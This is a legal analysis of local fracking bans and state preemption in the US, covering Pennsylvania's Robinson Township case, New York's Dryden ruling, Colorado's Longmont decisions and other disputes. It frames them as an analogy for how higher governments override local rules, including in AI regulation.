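# Municipal fracking bans, state preemption and what they suggest for state and federal AI regulation

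## Fracking, local bans and how a higher government overrides them

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a way of getting oil and gas out of rock too tight to release them unaided. From about 2010, as drilling moved into suburbs and farm country that had seen little of it, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties passed measures against fracking, many of them bans or temporary halts. Drilling companies, trade associations and state agencies challenged some of these measures in court as conflicting with state law, and a few legislatures passed statutes that cancelled the local rules outright. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The two governments may be a state and a city, as in nearly every fracking dispute, or the federal government and a state, as in the argument over who should regulate AI. Courts use much the same categories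 for both.

Nobody has an exact count of the local measures. *Creatures of Circumstance* (Ritchie, 2014), a survey by a law professor at the University of New Mexico, found no complete list. The closest was a catalogue by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch of about 435 local actions "against fracking", which Ritchie thought wrongly included some measures and missed others. Half of the entries, 218, came from New York, where the state's highest court upheld local bans in 2014. With so many of the listed measures in New York, the usual summary that the states won holds by number of states but is much less clear by number of towns.

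### What fracking is and why it divides a town

A crew drills a well hundreds or thousands of feet straight down, then often turns it sideways through the gas-bearing layer, sometimes for thousands of feet more. Pumps force fluid down the well at high pressure until the rock cracks. The fluid is mostly water, with chemical additives and a proppant (sand or ceramic pellets that hold the cracks open), according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency's public explainer *The Process of Unconventional Natural Gas Production*. When the pumping stops, pressure in the rock pushes fluid back to the surface. This "flowback" can carry the injected chemicals along with brine, metals and radioactive material from underground. Operators store it on site in tanks or pits, then in many cases inject it deep underground for disposal.

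Fracking was first used commercially in 1949, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). Combining it with horizontal drilling later opened up shale. Kansal and Field (2013), in *Approaches to Local Regulation of Shale Gas Development*, date the first commercial success to 1997, in the Barnett Shale around Fort Worth, Texas, and the rush into Pennsylvania's Marcellus Shale to 2008. Both formations lie under places where many people live.

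American property law lets an owner sell the minerals separately from the land above them. The person who signs the drilling lease and collects the royalties may therefore live in another state, while the family living near the well gets nothing from it. Ritchie points out that people who own or occupy the surface cast the vast majority of a town's votes, so mineral owners are outnumbered in local politics.

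Geology adds a second quarrel, because oil and gas do not stop at the town line. Operators space their wells to suit the pressure in a reservoir, and a gap in the pattern can leave oil and gas in the ground or shift production from one owner to another. Under a doctrine called the rule of capture, which the Texas Supreme Court has applied to fracking, a driller owns whatever a lawful well brings up, even if it flowed from beneath a neighbor's tract. A mineral owner inside a town with a ban may thus lose gas to a well just outside it. (The image of a shared pool fits older reservoirs better than shale, where the gas lies scattered through the rock. But a well that runs sideways for thousands of feet can still cross a boundary.)

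People who live near fracking sites bear most of the nuisance. Kansal and Field list noise from drilling and gas compression, lights that stay on around the clock, heavy trucks that damage the roads, and strain on water supplies, schools and clinics, as well as the fear of contaminated drinking water that first made fracking notorious. Fracking also brings towns money. Van de Biezenbos (2017), in *Where Oil Is King*, credits it with putting three Texas cities, Midland, Odessa and Laredo, among the fifteen American cities that recovered best from the 2008 recession. In a 2013 University of Texas poll she cites, 45 percent of the people familiar with fracking supported it and 41 percent opposed it.

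### Who regulates what

The federal government plays a limited role in regulating fracking. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 directs EPA to set minimum requirements for state programs that control underground injection of fluids. For two decades, neither EPA nor the states applied those requirements to fracking. An environmental group in Alabama challenged this, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that fracking was plainly underground injection. EPA then studied the fracking of coal seams, the practice at issue in Alabama, and reported in 2004 that the risk to drinking water was small except where operators used diesel fuel.

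In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress excluded fracking fluids and proppants, other than diesel fuels, from the definition of "underground injection". EPA confirmed in 2014 that operators need an injection permit for fracking only if they use diesel. *Hydraulic Fracturing*, a 2016 legal survey by the Congressional Research Service for members of Congress, explains that disposing of the wastewater by injection still requires a permit. It also describes the remaining federal oversight: permits for discharging wastewater into rivers, limits on some air emissions, and authority over drilling on federal land. Even on federal land, the government's authority over fracking was in doubt. The Interior Department issued a fracking rule for federal and Indian lands in 2015, and a federal judge in Wyoming set it aside the next year.

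The 2005 exemption removed a federal requirement but did not stop states from writing their own, so states and their towns had to settle who should control fracking.

Each state that produces oil or gas has an agency that licenses wells, such as the Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission or the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas despite its name. These agencies set the technical rules for how far apart wells must be, how operators line them with steel and cement, and where the waste goes. Their permits can also cover neighborhood matters. Ohio's 2011 permit for a single well in the city of Munroe Falls had 67 conditions, some of which covered noise, parking and tree trimming, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp* (2015).

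Towns and cities control land use. Zoning divides a town into districts and specifies what people may build or do in each. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, and judges have mostly deferred to local zoning decisions since. Local governments also maintain roads and regulate everyday nuisances such as noise and dust. Kansal and Field found that most states let localities decide which districts allow drilling but keep control of technical matters such as well casing. Because a zoning code can permit drilling in no district at all, a local land use decision can amount to a ban.

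### Where a city's power comes from

The first question about a city's law is whether the city had the power to pass it, and the second is whether state law displaces it. Under the older answer to the first question, Dillon's rule, a local government has only the powers the state has expressly granted it, those fairly implied by the grant, and those it cannot function without. The rule is named for John F. Dillon, who set it out in an 1872 treatise on municipal corporations. Texas counties, for example, generally cannot zone land, because the legislature has given them that power only around certain lakes, historic sites, military areas and recreation areas.

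Home rule gives local governments more freedom, because a state constitution or statute lets a city or county govern itself without specific permission for each law. In Colorado, for example, the state Supreme Court held in 1990 that the state could not stop Denver from requiring its employees to live in the city, because the question was a local one.

Home rule comes in two kinds. In states such as Colorado and California, the constitution protects a city's local affairs directly, and judges decide what counts as local. In others, including New Mexico and Montana, a home rule city may exercise any power the legislature has not denied it. Ritchie notes that this second kind was meant to take the decision away from judges but doubts that it has, because courts still have to decide whether a state law denies the power. Neither kind makes a city immune from state preemption, and most of the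 cities that lost fracking cases had home rule.

### How a higher law displaces a lower one

Courts in most states recognize three forms of preemption.

Express preemption is preemption stated in the text of the higher law. For example, according to Ballotpedia's *Energy infrastructure preemption conflicts between state and local governments* (2021), Kansas barred municipalities in 2021 from restricting a customer's use of a utility because of its energy source, which undid part of the city of Lawrence's renewable energy plan.

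In field preemption, a court infers from the breadth of the higher law that the legislature meant to regulate the whole subject alone, even if no sentence in the law says so. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2012 when it held that Arizona could not add its own penalties to the federal rules on registering noncitizens. Colorado courts call this implied preemption.

Conflict preemption applies when both governments may legislate on a subject but the lower law contradicts the higher one or interferes with it. Toledo, for example, could not require a city license from a man whom Ohio had already licensed to sell beer there. In Colorado the term is operational conflict.

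A higher government's standard can be a floor, which lower governments may exceed but not fall below, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. New York's law on restoring mined land once set a floor, since it let towns impose stricter restoration standards on gravel pits than the state did. Ohio set a ceiling when it barred its localities from requiring any zoning or other approval beyond the state's own for a licensed hazardous waste facility. Legislatures do not always make clear which they intend, and some of the fracking cases depended on that question.

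Even if no higher law overrides a local ban, the town may still owe money, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a regulation goes so far that it amounts to taking someone's property. Dallas faced a similar claim after it leased city land to a driller, Trinity East Energy, apparently for $19 million, and then refused the permits. Trinity sued for the value of the property and for breach of contract.

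### The main disputes

Either a court or a legislature can override a local ban, and the speed differs a good deal. The court route was slow in Longmont, a city north of Denver. Its residents voted a fracking ban into the city charter in November 2012, and the state's oil and gas trade association sued within weeks. The state commission and a local driller later joined the suit. A trial judge declared the ban invalid in July 2014 but suspended the order while the city appealed, and the Colorado Supreme Court did not rule against the city until May 2016. The ban stayed in force for those three and a half years. In a companion case decided the same day, the court reviewed a five-year pause on fracking in Fort Collins.

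Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban quickly, through legislation. The city's voters approved the ban in November 2014. The governor signed a law against such bans the following May, and the city council repealed the ban in June. Oklahoma and North Carolina passed similar laws in 2015.

The table gives the main disputes in ten states. When the New York Court of Appeals upheld two town bans in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden* in 2014, a statewide pause already prevented high-volume fracking, and the state announced its own prohibition that December. Louisiana's highest court voted four to three not to hear an appeal by St. Tammany Parish (a parish is Louisiana's version of a county). The parish's losses in the lower courts therefore stood, without a ruling on the merits from the highest court.

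| State | Local measure | Who decided, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Zoning bans in Dryden and Middlefield, 2011 | New York Court of Appeals, 2014 | Bans valid |
| Pennsylvania | Local zoning limits on drilling, which a 2012 state law (Act 13) overrode | Pennsylvania Supreme Court, 2013 | Override invalid; towns kept their zoning power |
| Ohio | Munroe Falls permit and zoning ordinances, 1980–1995 | Supreme Court of Ohio, 2015 | City may not enforce them against a state-licensed well |
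| Colorado | Longmont ban, 2012 | Colorado Supreme Court, 2016 | Ban invalid |
| Colorado | Fort Collins five-year pause, 2013 | Colorado Supreme Court, 2016 | Pause invalid |
| Colorado | Boulder County pause | County district court, 2017 | No ruling on validity; the pause had expired |
| Colorado | Longmont ban again, after a 2019 state law widened local powers | County district court, 2020 | Ban still invalid |
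| Texas | Denton ban, 2014 | Legislature (House Bill 40), 2015 | Local bans forbidden; Denton repealed its own |
| Oklahoma | No single ordinance; the law covers every municipality | Legislature (Senate Bill 809), 2015 | Local bans forbidden; cities keep zoning and minimum-distance rules |
| West Virginia | Morgantown ban, 2011 | State trial court, 2011 | Ban invalid |
| West Virginia | Fayette County ban on disposal of fracking waste | Federal district court, 2016 | Ban invalid |
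| New Mexico | Mora County ban on oil and gas extraction, 2013 | Federal district court, 2015 | Ban invalid |
| Louisiana | St. Tammany Parish zoning against a single drilling project | Lower state courts; Louisiana Supreme Court refused the appeal, 2016 | Parish may not block the well |
| California | Monterey County's Measure Z, 2016, against fracking, new wells and wastewater injection | California Supreme Court, 2023 | Bans on new wells and injection invalid; fracking ban not before the court. A 2024 state law then gave localities power to limit drilling |

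## Finding a power the legislature cannot take away

A state legislature can override most local laws by passing an ordinary statute. Anyone drafting a local restriction should therefore find out early whether the town has a power that a statute cannot remove, which in practice means a power or duty written into a constitution. Pennsylvania's towns had one, and in 2013 they used it to defeat a state law that required them to accept gas wells in residential districts. That protection is narrower than it first seemed, and local governments that claimed similar protection on other grounds lost.

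### Huntley & Huntley: a power that rested on a statute

Pennsylvania towns had some control over gas wells before 2013, but only because a court interpreted a statute to allow it. In 2005 an engineering company, Huntley & Huntley, leased about ten acres in a single-family district of Oakmont, a borough outside Pittsburgh, and obtained a state permit for a gas well there. The borough council refused permission. Huntley argued that the council could not block the well, because the state's Oil and Gas Act already regulated where wells could go.

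The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Huntley & Huntley, Inc. v. Borough Council of the Borough of Oakmont* (2009). The act barred local zoning rules on "the same features of oil and gas well operations" that the state regulated. The court reasoned that a well's location is not a feature of its operation, because location does not concern how a crew builds, runs or plugs the well. The act also barred zoning that served the act's own purposes. The act and Oakmont's zoning both protected public safety, but the court concluded that Oakmont mainly wanted to preserve a neighborhood's residential character. A town could therefore keep wells out of its residential districts. The court added that this did not entitle towns to lengthen the state's setbacks (minimum distances from buildings and water) or to put conditions on the technical side of drilling.

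Oakmont lost the case anyway. Its solicitor had written to the company that a gas well counted as "extraction of minerals", which the borough's ordinance allowed in that district with a special permit. After neighbors objected at a hearing, the council decided gas was not a mineral. The justices would not defer to the borough's interpretation because it had changed in the middle of the dispute, and the company got its permit. A town that wants to keep wells out of a district should write that into its ordinance before anyone applies to drill.

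The following year the Commonwealth Court, an appeals court that hears cases involving government, upheld a Fayette County zoning ordinance aimed at gas drilling. The law firm Duane Morris asked in the title of a client alert, *Wiggle Room for Local Regulation of Marcellus Gas Drilling* (2010), whether the decision was a "potentially reversible error".

The legislature could reverse all of this without going to court. The Huntley opinion described municipalities as "creatures of the state" with no inherent powers. (States are not creatures of Congress in this sense, which matters for federal preemption.) The opinion also said twice that its reading held "absent further legislative guidance", and the legislature provided that guidance three years later.

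### What Act 13 required of every municipality

Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 13 in February 2012 to speed up gas production from the Marcellus Shale and regulate it under one set of rules. The act also set up impact fees on new wells and sent much of the money to municipalities, according to law professors Dernbach, May and Kristl (2022) in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. In exchange, towns lost most of their control. One section reserved the regulation of oil and gas to state environmental law and excluded local ordinances altogether. Another required every local zoning ordinance to allow for the "reasonable development" of oil and gas and defined that term.

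Justice Max Baer, whose separate opinion in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* supplied the deciding vote, listed what towns now had to accept in residential and agricultural districts:

- gas wells, at 500 feet from existing buildings and water wells, with the well site 300 feet from the nearest property line;
- compressor stations, at 750 feet from buildings and 200 feet from the property line;
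- gas processing plants, at the same distances but in agricultural districts only;
- truck traffic of any amount, unless the vehicles were overweight;
- round-the-clock work and lighting, with noise limits only for compressor stations and processing plants.

A town could in some cases shorten these distances if a landowner or driller asked, but it could not lengthen them. The act also kept wells away from streams and wetlands, but it required the state's Department of Environmental Protection to waive that protection for any operator who submitted a plan with extra safeguards. Neighbors and towns could not appeal a waiver. Opponents complained that the act had made it easier for Chevron to put a drilling rig in a cornfield than for a church to build a ten-pew chapel there.

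Robinson Township and six other municipalities sued, along with an environmental group, two local officials and a doctor who objected to the act's secrecy rules on fracking chemicals. In July 2012 the Commonwealth Court struck down the zoning mandates 4–3 but upheld the clause that excluded local ordinances.

### One result, two arguments

In December 2013 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down both by a vote of four to two, with the seventh justice not taking part. The four justices in the majority did not all agree on the reason.

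Chief Justice Ronald Castille wrote a plurality opinion for himself and two colleagues. It had the most support on the winning side but less than a majority of the court, so its reasoning did not bind later courts. The opinion relied on the Environmental Rights Amendment, which Pennsylvania's voters added to the state constitution in 1971 by a margin of four to one. The amendment gives the people a right to "clean air, pure water" and the preservation of the environment's scenic and historic values. It also makes the state's public natural resources the common property of all the people, including future generations, and names the Commonwealth as trustee of those resources, with a duty to "conserve and maintain" them.

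For forty years the amendment had little effect in court. Since 1973 judges had mostly applied a balancing test that asked whether officials had followed the relevant statutes, made a reasonable effort to limit the damage, and avoided harm that clearly outweighed the benefits. Under that test, a statute that removed a town's responsibility for the environment also removed any claim under the amendment, and the Commonwealth Court rejected the claim on that ground in 2012.

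Castille went back to the amendment's text. It sits in Article I of the constitution, beside free speech and property, and rights in that article limit the government even if the legislature has passed no law to carry them out. It names "the Commonwealth" as trustee, which the plurality read as every level of government and not the legislature alone. Each township therefore has its own constitutional duty to look after the local environment. The legislature may take back powers it gave to towns by statute, but not the authority a town needs to carry out a constitutional duty. This reasoning avoided the rule that towns have no inherent powers, because the township's authority over drilling now came from the constitution.

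The clause that excluded local ordinances was therefore invalid, because it removed that authority. The zoning mandates failed for two reasons. A town that must admit industry to every district cannot conserve much, and the mandates would burden some communities far more than others, even though a trustee must act for the benefit of "all the people".

Baer called this a pioneering opinion but declined to join its central part. He thought the towns had made a better and narrower argument from substantive due process, the doctrine that a law restricting property or liberty must bear a real relationship to public welfare. He said zoning rests on the old maxim that people should use their own property so as not to injure their neighbors. The state had replied that only a government can violate someone's constitutional rights, so a neighbor who drills cannot. Baer thought the state itself committed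 the violation by making towns pass ordinances that let drillers harm the people next door. He also doubted that a single set of distances could suit a state where Philadelphia has 11,450 people per square mile and Cameron County has 13. He was skeptical that a statewide scheme could protect neighbors well enough, though he did not rule it out.

A town outside Pennsylvania can use the plurality's reasoning only if its state constitution has a provision like the Environmental Rights Amendment. Any town could try Baer's argument, which relies only on the property and due process clauses of a state constitution or on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the federal one. But no other justice joined him, and his argument is suited to statutes that order towns to allow industry in residential districts. It would probably do little against a law like Oklahoma's of 2015, which forbids bans but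 lets cities keep their zoning and setback rules.

The dissenters accepted neither argument. Justice Thomas Saylor thought the legislature held the primary role as trustee and that local governments had no "vested entitlement" to dictate how it carried out its duties. Justice Michael Eakin worried that the decision strengthened towns at the state's expense. Both objections have some merit. The amendment does not mention townships, although the plurality's best answer is that it does not mention the legislature either. A trustee with more than 2,500 local branches may also manage a shared resource badly.

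### What the rulings of 2014 to 2017 settled

The Supreme Court sent the remaining questions back to the Commonwealth Court, which in July 2014 struck down nearly all of Act 13's other provisions on local government. According to the law firm Babst Calland (2016), an older preemption clause, carried over from the statute in the Oakmont case, appeared to survive. Towns were in roughly the same position as after Huntley, able to decide where wells could go but not how operators ran them.

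It was still unclear how much weight the plurality's reading of the amendment would carry. Blank Rome's *Robinson Township Decision*, a hostile law firm commentary, noted that only three justices had relied on the amendment and questioned the opinion's value as precedent. In April 2015 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* brief, filed with Pennsylvania business groups, urged the Supreme Court to declare the plurality opinion not binding. The court did not settle the question when it next ruled in the case, in September 2016, but it struck down the last contested sections of Act 13, including provisions on spill notices and on eminent domain, the power to take private land.

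In June 2017, a majority of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court adopted the plurality's approach, as the court confirmed in a later ruling in the same case. The case concerned the legislature's decision to move some of the income from gas leases in state forests into the general budget. The court discarded the 1973 balancing test and held that the state must manage public resources as a trustee, so it could not treat lease royalties as ordinary revenue (Pennsylvania Supreme Court, 2017). The 2017 opinion also repeated that the trustee's duties bind local governments.

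The 2017 ruling made the amendment enforceable law in Pennsylvania, but it dealt with forests the public already owned. It did not decide what the amendment requires of a township that zones private farmland.

### Why the amendment protects a choice more than a ban

A duty that binds towns can also expose them to lawsuits. Dernbach and colleagues predicted that residents might use the amendment to challenge a town's own zoning, or its failure to zone, and residents soon did.

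In 2010, Allegheny Township, in Westmoreland County, passed an ordinance that allowed oil and gas wells in every zoning district, subject to conditions on noise, working hours, fencing and emergency plans. In 2014 it gave CNX Gas a permit for a site with six planned wells on a 330-acre farm. Three neighbors, roughly 900 to 1,200 feet away, argued that the ordinance did in the township what Act 13 had tried to do statewide. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld the ordinance in *Frederick v. Allegheny Township Zoning Hearing Board* (2018). The majority reasoned that Act 13 was unconstitutional because it took decisions about where to drill away from towns, whereas this township had made its own decision. The 2013 ruling did not require a town to keep drilling out of any district.

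Judge Patricia McCullough dissented. She thought the ordinance had the same flaw as Act 13, and she would have required the township to show that wells were compatible with the other uses in all its districts. The facts before the court favored the majority. The zoning board had found that companies already leased about 12,000 of the township's 20,000 acres, that landowners had received more than $12 million in rents in 2014, and that gas wells had long coexisted with farming there. The board had also rejected the neighbors' main witnesses as poorly informed about the site, and the neighbors did not contest its findings on appeal, so residents with stronger evidence might do better.

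Towns have to follow their own ordinances. Fairfield Township's zoning did not mention gas wells, but officials approved one as similar to uses the ordinance allowed. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court threw out the approval in 2018 because the company had not shown that the well was similar to those uses.

Pennsylvania also makes it difficult for a municipality to ban a lawful business outright. Under the state's exclusionary zoning rule, a municipality that bars a legitimate land use from its whole territory loses the usual presumption that its zoning is valid, and must show that the exclusion serves public health, safety or welfare. The state Supreme Court applied the rule decades before the shale boom, in *Exton Quarries v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1967), against a township that had banned quarrying. Pennsylvania's planning code also requires zoning ordinances to provide for the reasonable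 development of minerals, which it defines to include natural gas.

A town that bans wells entirely therefore has to justify keeping them off all its land, while a town that confines them to certain districts starts with a presumption that its ordinance is valid. The *Frederick* majority left little room to argue that the amendment itself justifies a ban. It held that the 2013 decision did not let municipalities exceed the powers the legislature had given them or duplicate the work of state environmental agencies.

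Some opponents of drilling saw this limit on the day of the ruling. Thomas Linzey, who directed the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), welcomed the decision in a statement on CELDF's *Pennsylvania's Act 13* page but added that it "does not stop fracking of Pennsylvania's communities". Cecil Township, one of the seven municipal plaintiffs, later chose a long setback instead of a ban.

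### Longmont and the right to safety

Citizen groups defending Longmont's fracking ban tried to use the Pennsylvania argument in Colorado. Colorado's constitution declares that all people have inalienable rights, including the rights to defend their lives, protect their property and seek their safety and happiness. The groups argued that no state statute could override the ban because it protected those rights.

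The Colorado Supreme Court, which had already found that the ban conflicted with state law, rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the groups admitted that no earlier case had used the clause in this way. Second, almost any local rule concerns someone's life, property, safety or happiness, so under their reading almost any local rule could override a state statute, and the constitution's home rule provision would have no purpose. Third, the Pennsylvania decision rested on an amendment that Colorado does not have, and no Colorado court had adopted the public trust doctrine, the principle that a government holds natural resources as a trustee for the people.

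The objection that the groups' argument proves too much is the hardest to answer. Their best reply is that a court could limit the right to serious health threats and examine the evidence for each one. The groups argued that the safety of fracking in Longmont was a disputed fact that needed a trial, but the court held that the ban would obstruct state law whether or not fracking was safe. No judge weighed the evidence of harm as part of a rights claim.

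### Mora County, Grant Township and the right of self-government

The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund helped local governments make a much bolder claim. Their "community rights" ordinances declared that residents have an inherent right to govern themselves, which neither a state nor a corporation may override.

In April 2013 the commissioners of Mora County, a thinly populated county in northern New Mexico, passed an ordinance that banned oil and gas extraction by corporations. It also denied corporations that violated the ban the constitutional rights of persons, including those under the First and Fifth Amendments. A Shell subsidiary that held leases in the county sued, and a federal judge struck down the ordinance in January 2015, in *SWEPI v. Mora County*. The provision on corporate rights was the most obvious problem, because a county cannot cancel rights that federal courts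 recognize under the U.S. Constitution. The judge found that the provision violated the First Amendment. The ban itself also failed, because it prohibited what New Mexico law allowed. The judge did not think state law occupied the whole field, so a more modest county ordinance might have survived. But he found that the invalid parts could not be separated from the rest, so the whole ordinance was invalid.

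Grant Township, a community of about 700 people in western Pennsylvania, had more legal support to draw on because the Environmental Rights Amendment applied there. Its 2014 ordinance targeted a well where Pennsylvania General Energy planned to dispose of fracking wastewater. The township banned the disposal and, like Mora County, tried to strip corporations of legal rights. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge held that the township had exceeded its powers under state law and that the ban unlawfully excluded a legitimate land use. Voters responded that November by adopting a home rule charter with the same ban. In 2018 the judge ordered two of the township's lawyers to pay $52,000 toward the company's legal costs because they had kept pressing arguments that courts had already rejected.

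Defenders of these ordinances know that current law is against them. They argue that judges created the doctrine that subordinates towns to states, that the people's right to govern themselves is older than any legislature, and that earlier movements also had to break settled law to change it. This political argument has a respectable history, but it is unlikely to help someone who needs a restriction to hold next year. Both ordinances relied on a right that courts do not recognize, and both prompted a lawsuit from a corporation with a strong federal claim.

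Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection sued Grant Township in 2017 to overturn its charter. In March 2020, with that suit still pending, the department withdrew the state permit for the disposal well and gave the charter's ban as its reason. The township's defenders still cite this result, but no court had ruled that the ban was valid.

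## Reading what the higher law says it displaces

Few towns can rely on a provision like Pennsylvania's Environmental Rights Amendment. Without one, a local restriction holds only if the state's drilling law does not override it. The next step is to read that law's supersession clause, which identifies the local laws the statute displaces. It is often followed by a savings clause, which lists the local laws that stay in force. Small differences in wording can decide a case. New York, Ohio and Louisiana each put a state agency in charge of drilling, but zoning that kept wells out survived in New York and failed in Louisiana, and Ohio's highest court left the question open.

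### Two towns in New York

Dryden, a town of fewer than 15,000 people outside Ithaca, had no history of drilling when gas companies began leasing land there in 2006. By 2011 Anschutz Exploration held leases on about 22,200 acres, more than a third of the town, and had spent about $5.1 million there. Residents brought the town board a petition with 1,594 signatures. In August 2011 the board voted unanimously to amend the zoning ordinance so that nobody could use land in Dryden to explore for, produce or store gas or oil.

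Middlefield, a farming and tourist town that includes part of Cooperstown, commissioned a study of fracking's likely effects and adopted a similar ban the same year. Both towns believed their zoning already excluded drilling because it did not list drilling as a permitted use, but they decided to state the exclusion explicitly. Oakmont, Pennsylvania, had lost its case because it had not done so.

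Anschutz sued Dryden within weeks, and a leaseholder in Middlefield sued that town. Both relied on the supersession clause in New York's Oil, Gas and Solution Mining Law, which displaces local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries" but preserves local governments' jurisdiction over local roads and their rights under the property tax law. The companies argued that a ban on drilling obviously relates to the regulation of drilling, and that the state could not have one energy policy if each of its 932 towns had its own.

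The towns won in every court. In June 2014 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld both bans by five votes to two. The case is named for Mark Wallach, the bankruptcy trustee of Norse Energy, which had taken over the Dryden suit.

The companies conceded that towns would ordinarily have the power to exclude drilling, and argued only that this clause had removed it. The court required a "clear expression of legislative intent" before it would find that the legislature had displaced local zoning. An ambiguous clause would therefore leave the towns' power in place.

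### Frew Run: where and how

The judges already had a precedent on a very similar clause. In *Frew Run Gravel Products v. Town of Carroll* (1987), a company wanted to open a sand and gravel mine where the town's zoning did not allow one. It argued that the state's mining law, which superseded local laws "relating to the extractive mining industry", displaced the zoning.

The court considered the plain words of the clause, the statute as a whole and the legislative history. It decided that the town's zoning related to land use, not to the mining industry. A town could not regulate how a company mined, but it could decide where mining took place.

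A rule that keeps a mine off a site affects the mining business, but the court based the distinction on the legislature's purpose. The legislature wanted to replace a patchwork of local operating rules with a single set of standards. Zoning does not interfere with that purpose, because a company that opens a mine still follows one set of rules for running it and restoring the land.

In the Dryden case the court applied the same three tests and gave most weight to the text. The companies tried to distinguish the oil and gas clause from the mining clause in several ways. Anschutz pointed out that the oil and gas clause displaced local "ordinances" as well as local laws, and took "ordinances" to mean zoning ordinances. In *Anschutz Exploration Corp. v Town of Dryden* (2012), the Supreme Court of Tompkins County (a trial court, despite the name) rejected this argument because New York towns can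 enact zoning by ordinance or by local law.

The savings clause gave the companies a better argument. They said roads and taxes have nothing to do with operations, so the legislature would not have needed to save local power over them if it meant to displace only operating rules. The trial judge answered that fracking a single well can take as many as 200 truckloads of water. The Court of Appeals agreed that local limits on daily truck trips, or on the weight and length of vehicles, directly affect how a company operates, so the statute would have displaced them without the savings clause. The court gave a similar answer on taxes, because New York lets localities tax wells according to how much they produce. This reasoning is convincing for trucks but less so for taxes, since a tax on output leaves a company free to drill as it likes.

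The court then compared the clause with New York statutes that do displace zoning, and found that these often mention it by name:

- The law on hazardous waste facilities bars municipalities from requiring any approval for a site, including conformity with local zoning.
- The law on group homes treats each home as a family unit for the purposes of local ordinances.
- The casino law treats gambling at a licensed site as an approved activity under local zoning.

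The court added that such laws typically give localities some other say in siting decisions. The state has to consider how a hazardous waste facility would affect its host municipality and whether the facility fits local zoning. A municipality can object to the location of a group home, and officials who choose casino sites have to weigh local impacts and community support. The companies could point to no comparable provision in the oil and gas law. Someone drafting a law to displace local zoning should therefore name zoning in the text and give localities a substitute for the control they lose.

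The rest of the statute also favored the towns, though less clearly. It directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to regulate how companies drill, space and plug wells. One of its aims is to prevent "waste", and the companies argued that a ban wastes the gas it leaves in the ground. The court replied that the statute uses "waste" as a technical term for inefficient drilling and production, which doesn't include a decision not to drill. The companies had a stronger point about another aim, a "greater ultimate recovery" of oil and gas, since a town without wells recovers nothing. The court treated this aim as part of the same concern with inefficient drilling.

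The legislative history contained little about the supersession clause. State policy in 1963 was to "foster, encourage and promote" oil and gas production. In 1978 the legislature replaced those words with "regulate" and gave the job of promoting production to an energy office. It added the clause in 1981, in a bill meant to give the department more money and stronger enforcement powers during a drilling boom. The papers behind that bill mention the clause once, without explanation, and the relevant passages do not mention zoning. Because the court required a clear expression of intent, this lack of evidence helped the towns.

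### Whether a town must allow drilling somewhere

As a fallback, the companies argued that a town could not keep wells out of all its districts, even if it could keep them out of some, as the town in *Frew Run* had done with gravel mining. The court had rejected the same argument in *Gernatt Asphalt v. Sardinia* (1996), where a town had removed mining from the permitted uses in every district. It held that a town with minerals in the ground does not have to allow mining, as long as the restriction is a reasonable use of its power to protect the community. Pennsylvania's exclusionary zoning rule gives towns there less freedom.

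*Gernatt* was an imperfect precedent for oil and gas. In 1991, before the case reached the court, the legislature amended the mining law to include the *Frew Run* ruling, but it did not make the same change to the oil and gas law. The trial judge in Dryden counted this in the town's favor because the legislature still had not clearly expressed an intent to displace zoning. A driller could argue instead that the legislature chose to protect zoning from the mining law but not from the oil and gas law. The presumption in favor of local zoning settled the matter, and a court without it might have ruled the other way.

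In a dissent that one colleague joined, Judge Eugene Pigott rejected the majority's treatment of the bans as ordinary zoning. He accepted that a town may divide its land into zones and list what people may do in each. But he wrote that "prohibition of certain activities is, in effect, regulation", and he thought Dryden and Middlefield had regulated the industry "under the pretext of zoning" because they prohibited it everywhere and described in detail what they prohibited.

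Dryden's ordinance gave Pigott some support. It listed derricks, machinery, waste disposal and "support activities", and it declared state and federal drilling permits invalid within the town. The trial judge struck down the permit provision, but the ban survived. Pigott had more trouble with *Gernatt*, which also involved a town-wide ban. He distinguished it because the town there had only listed a prohibited use. If that is the difference, his objection is partly to the drafting, and a town can meet much of it by listing oil and gas extraction among its prohibited uses and leaving out equipment and permits.

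The majority took no position on whether fracking was good or bad for New York, and said the legislature could override the towns if it chose. Hall (2014), in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing*, counted 180 municipalities whose bans or pauses the ruling vindicated. The ruling did not stop any drilling, because the statewide pause was still in force.

A town's power to ban is also limited for businesses that already operate there. In 2023, the Court of Appeals returned to the mining law in a dispute over a Southampton sand mine that had operated since the 1960s. The New York Law Journal (2023) concluded from the ruling that a town may prohibit sand mining, at least where the mine is not a "prior nonconforming use", meaning a use that was lawful before the town changed its zoning.

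### "Sole and exclusive authority" in Ohio

Ohio's drilling law once let local governments set their own health and safety standards as long as these were at least as restrictive as the state's. In 2004 the legislature repealed those local powers and called for "uniform statewide regulation". *Section 1509.02* of the Ohio Revised Code now gives a division of the state's natural resources department "sole and exclusive authority to regulate the permitting, location, and spacing" of wells.

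The statute preserves local control over streets and heavy-vehicle permits, but localities may not use that control in a way that "discriminates against, unfairly impedes, or obstructs" drilling. New York's savings clause for roads has no such limit.

The city of Munroe Falls, in Summit County, tried to enforce five older ordinances against Beck Energy, which had a state permit for a well there. One required a zoning certificate before any construction or excavation. The other four applied only to drilling. They required the city council's approval for each well, an $800 fee, a $2,000 bond, and a public hearing with notice to every owner and resident within 1,000 feet. A violation could bring six months in jail, and each day counted as a separate offense. Soon after drilling began in 2011, the city ordered the company to stop and went to court. It won before the trial judge but lost on appeal.

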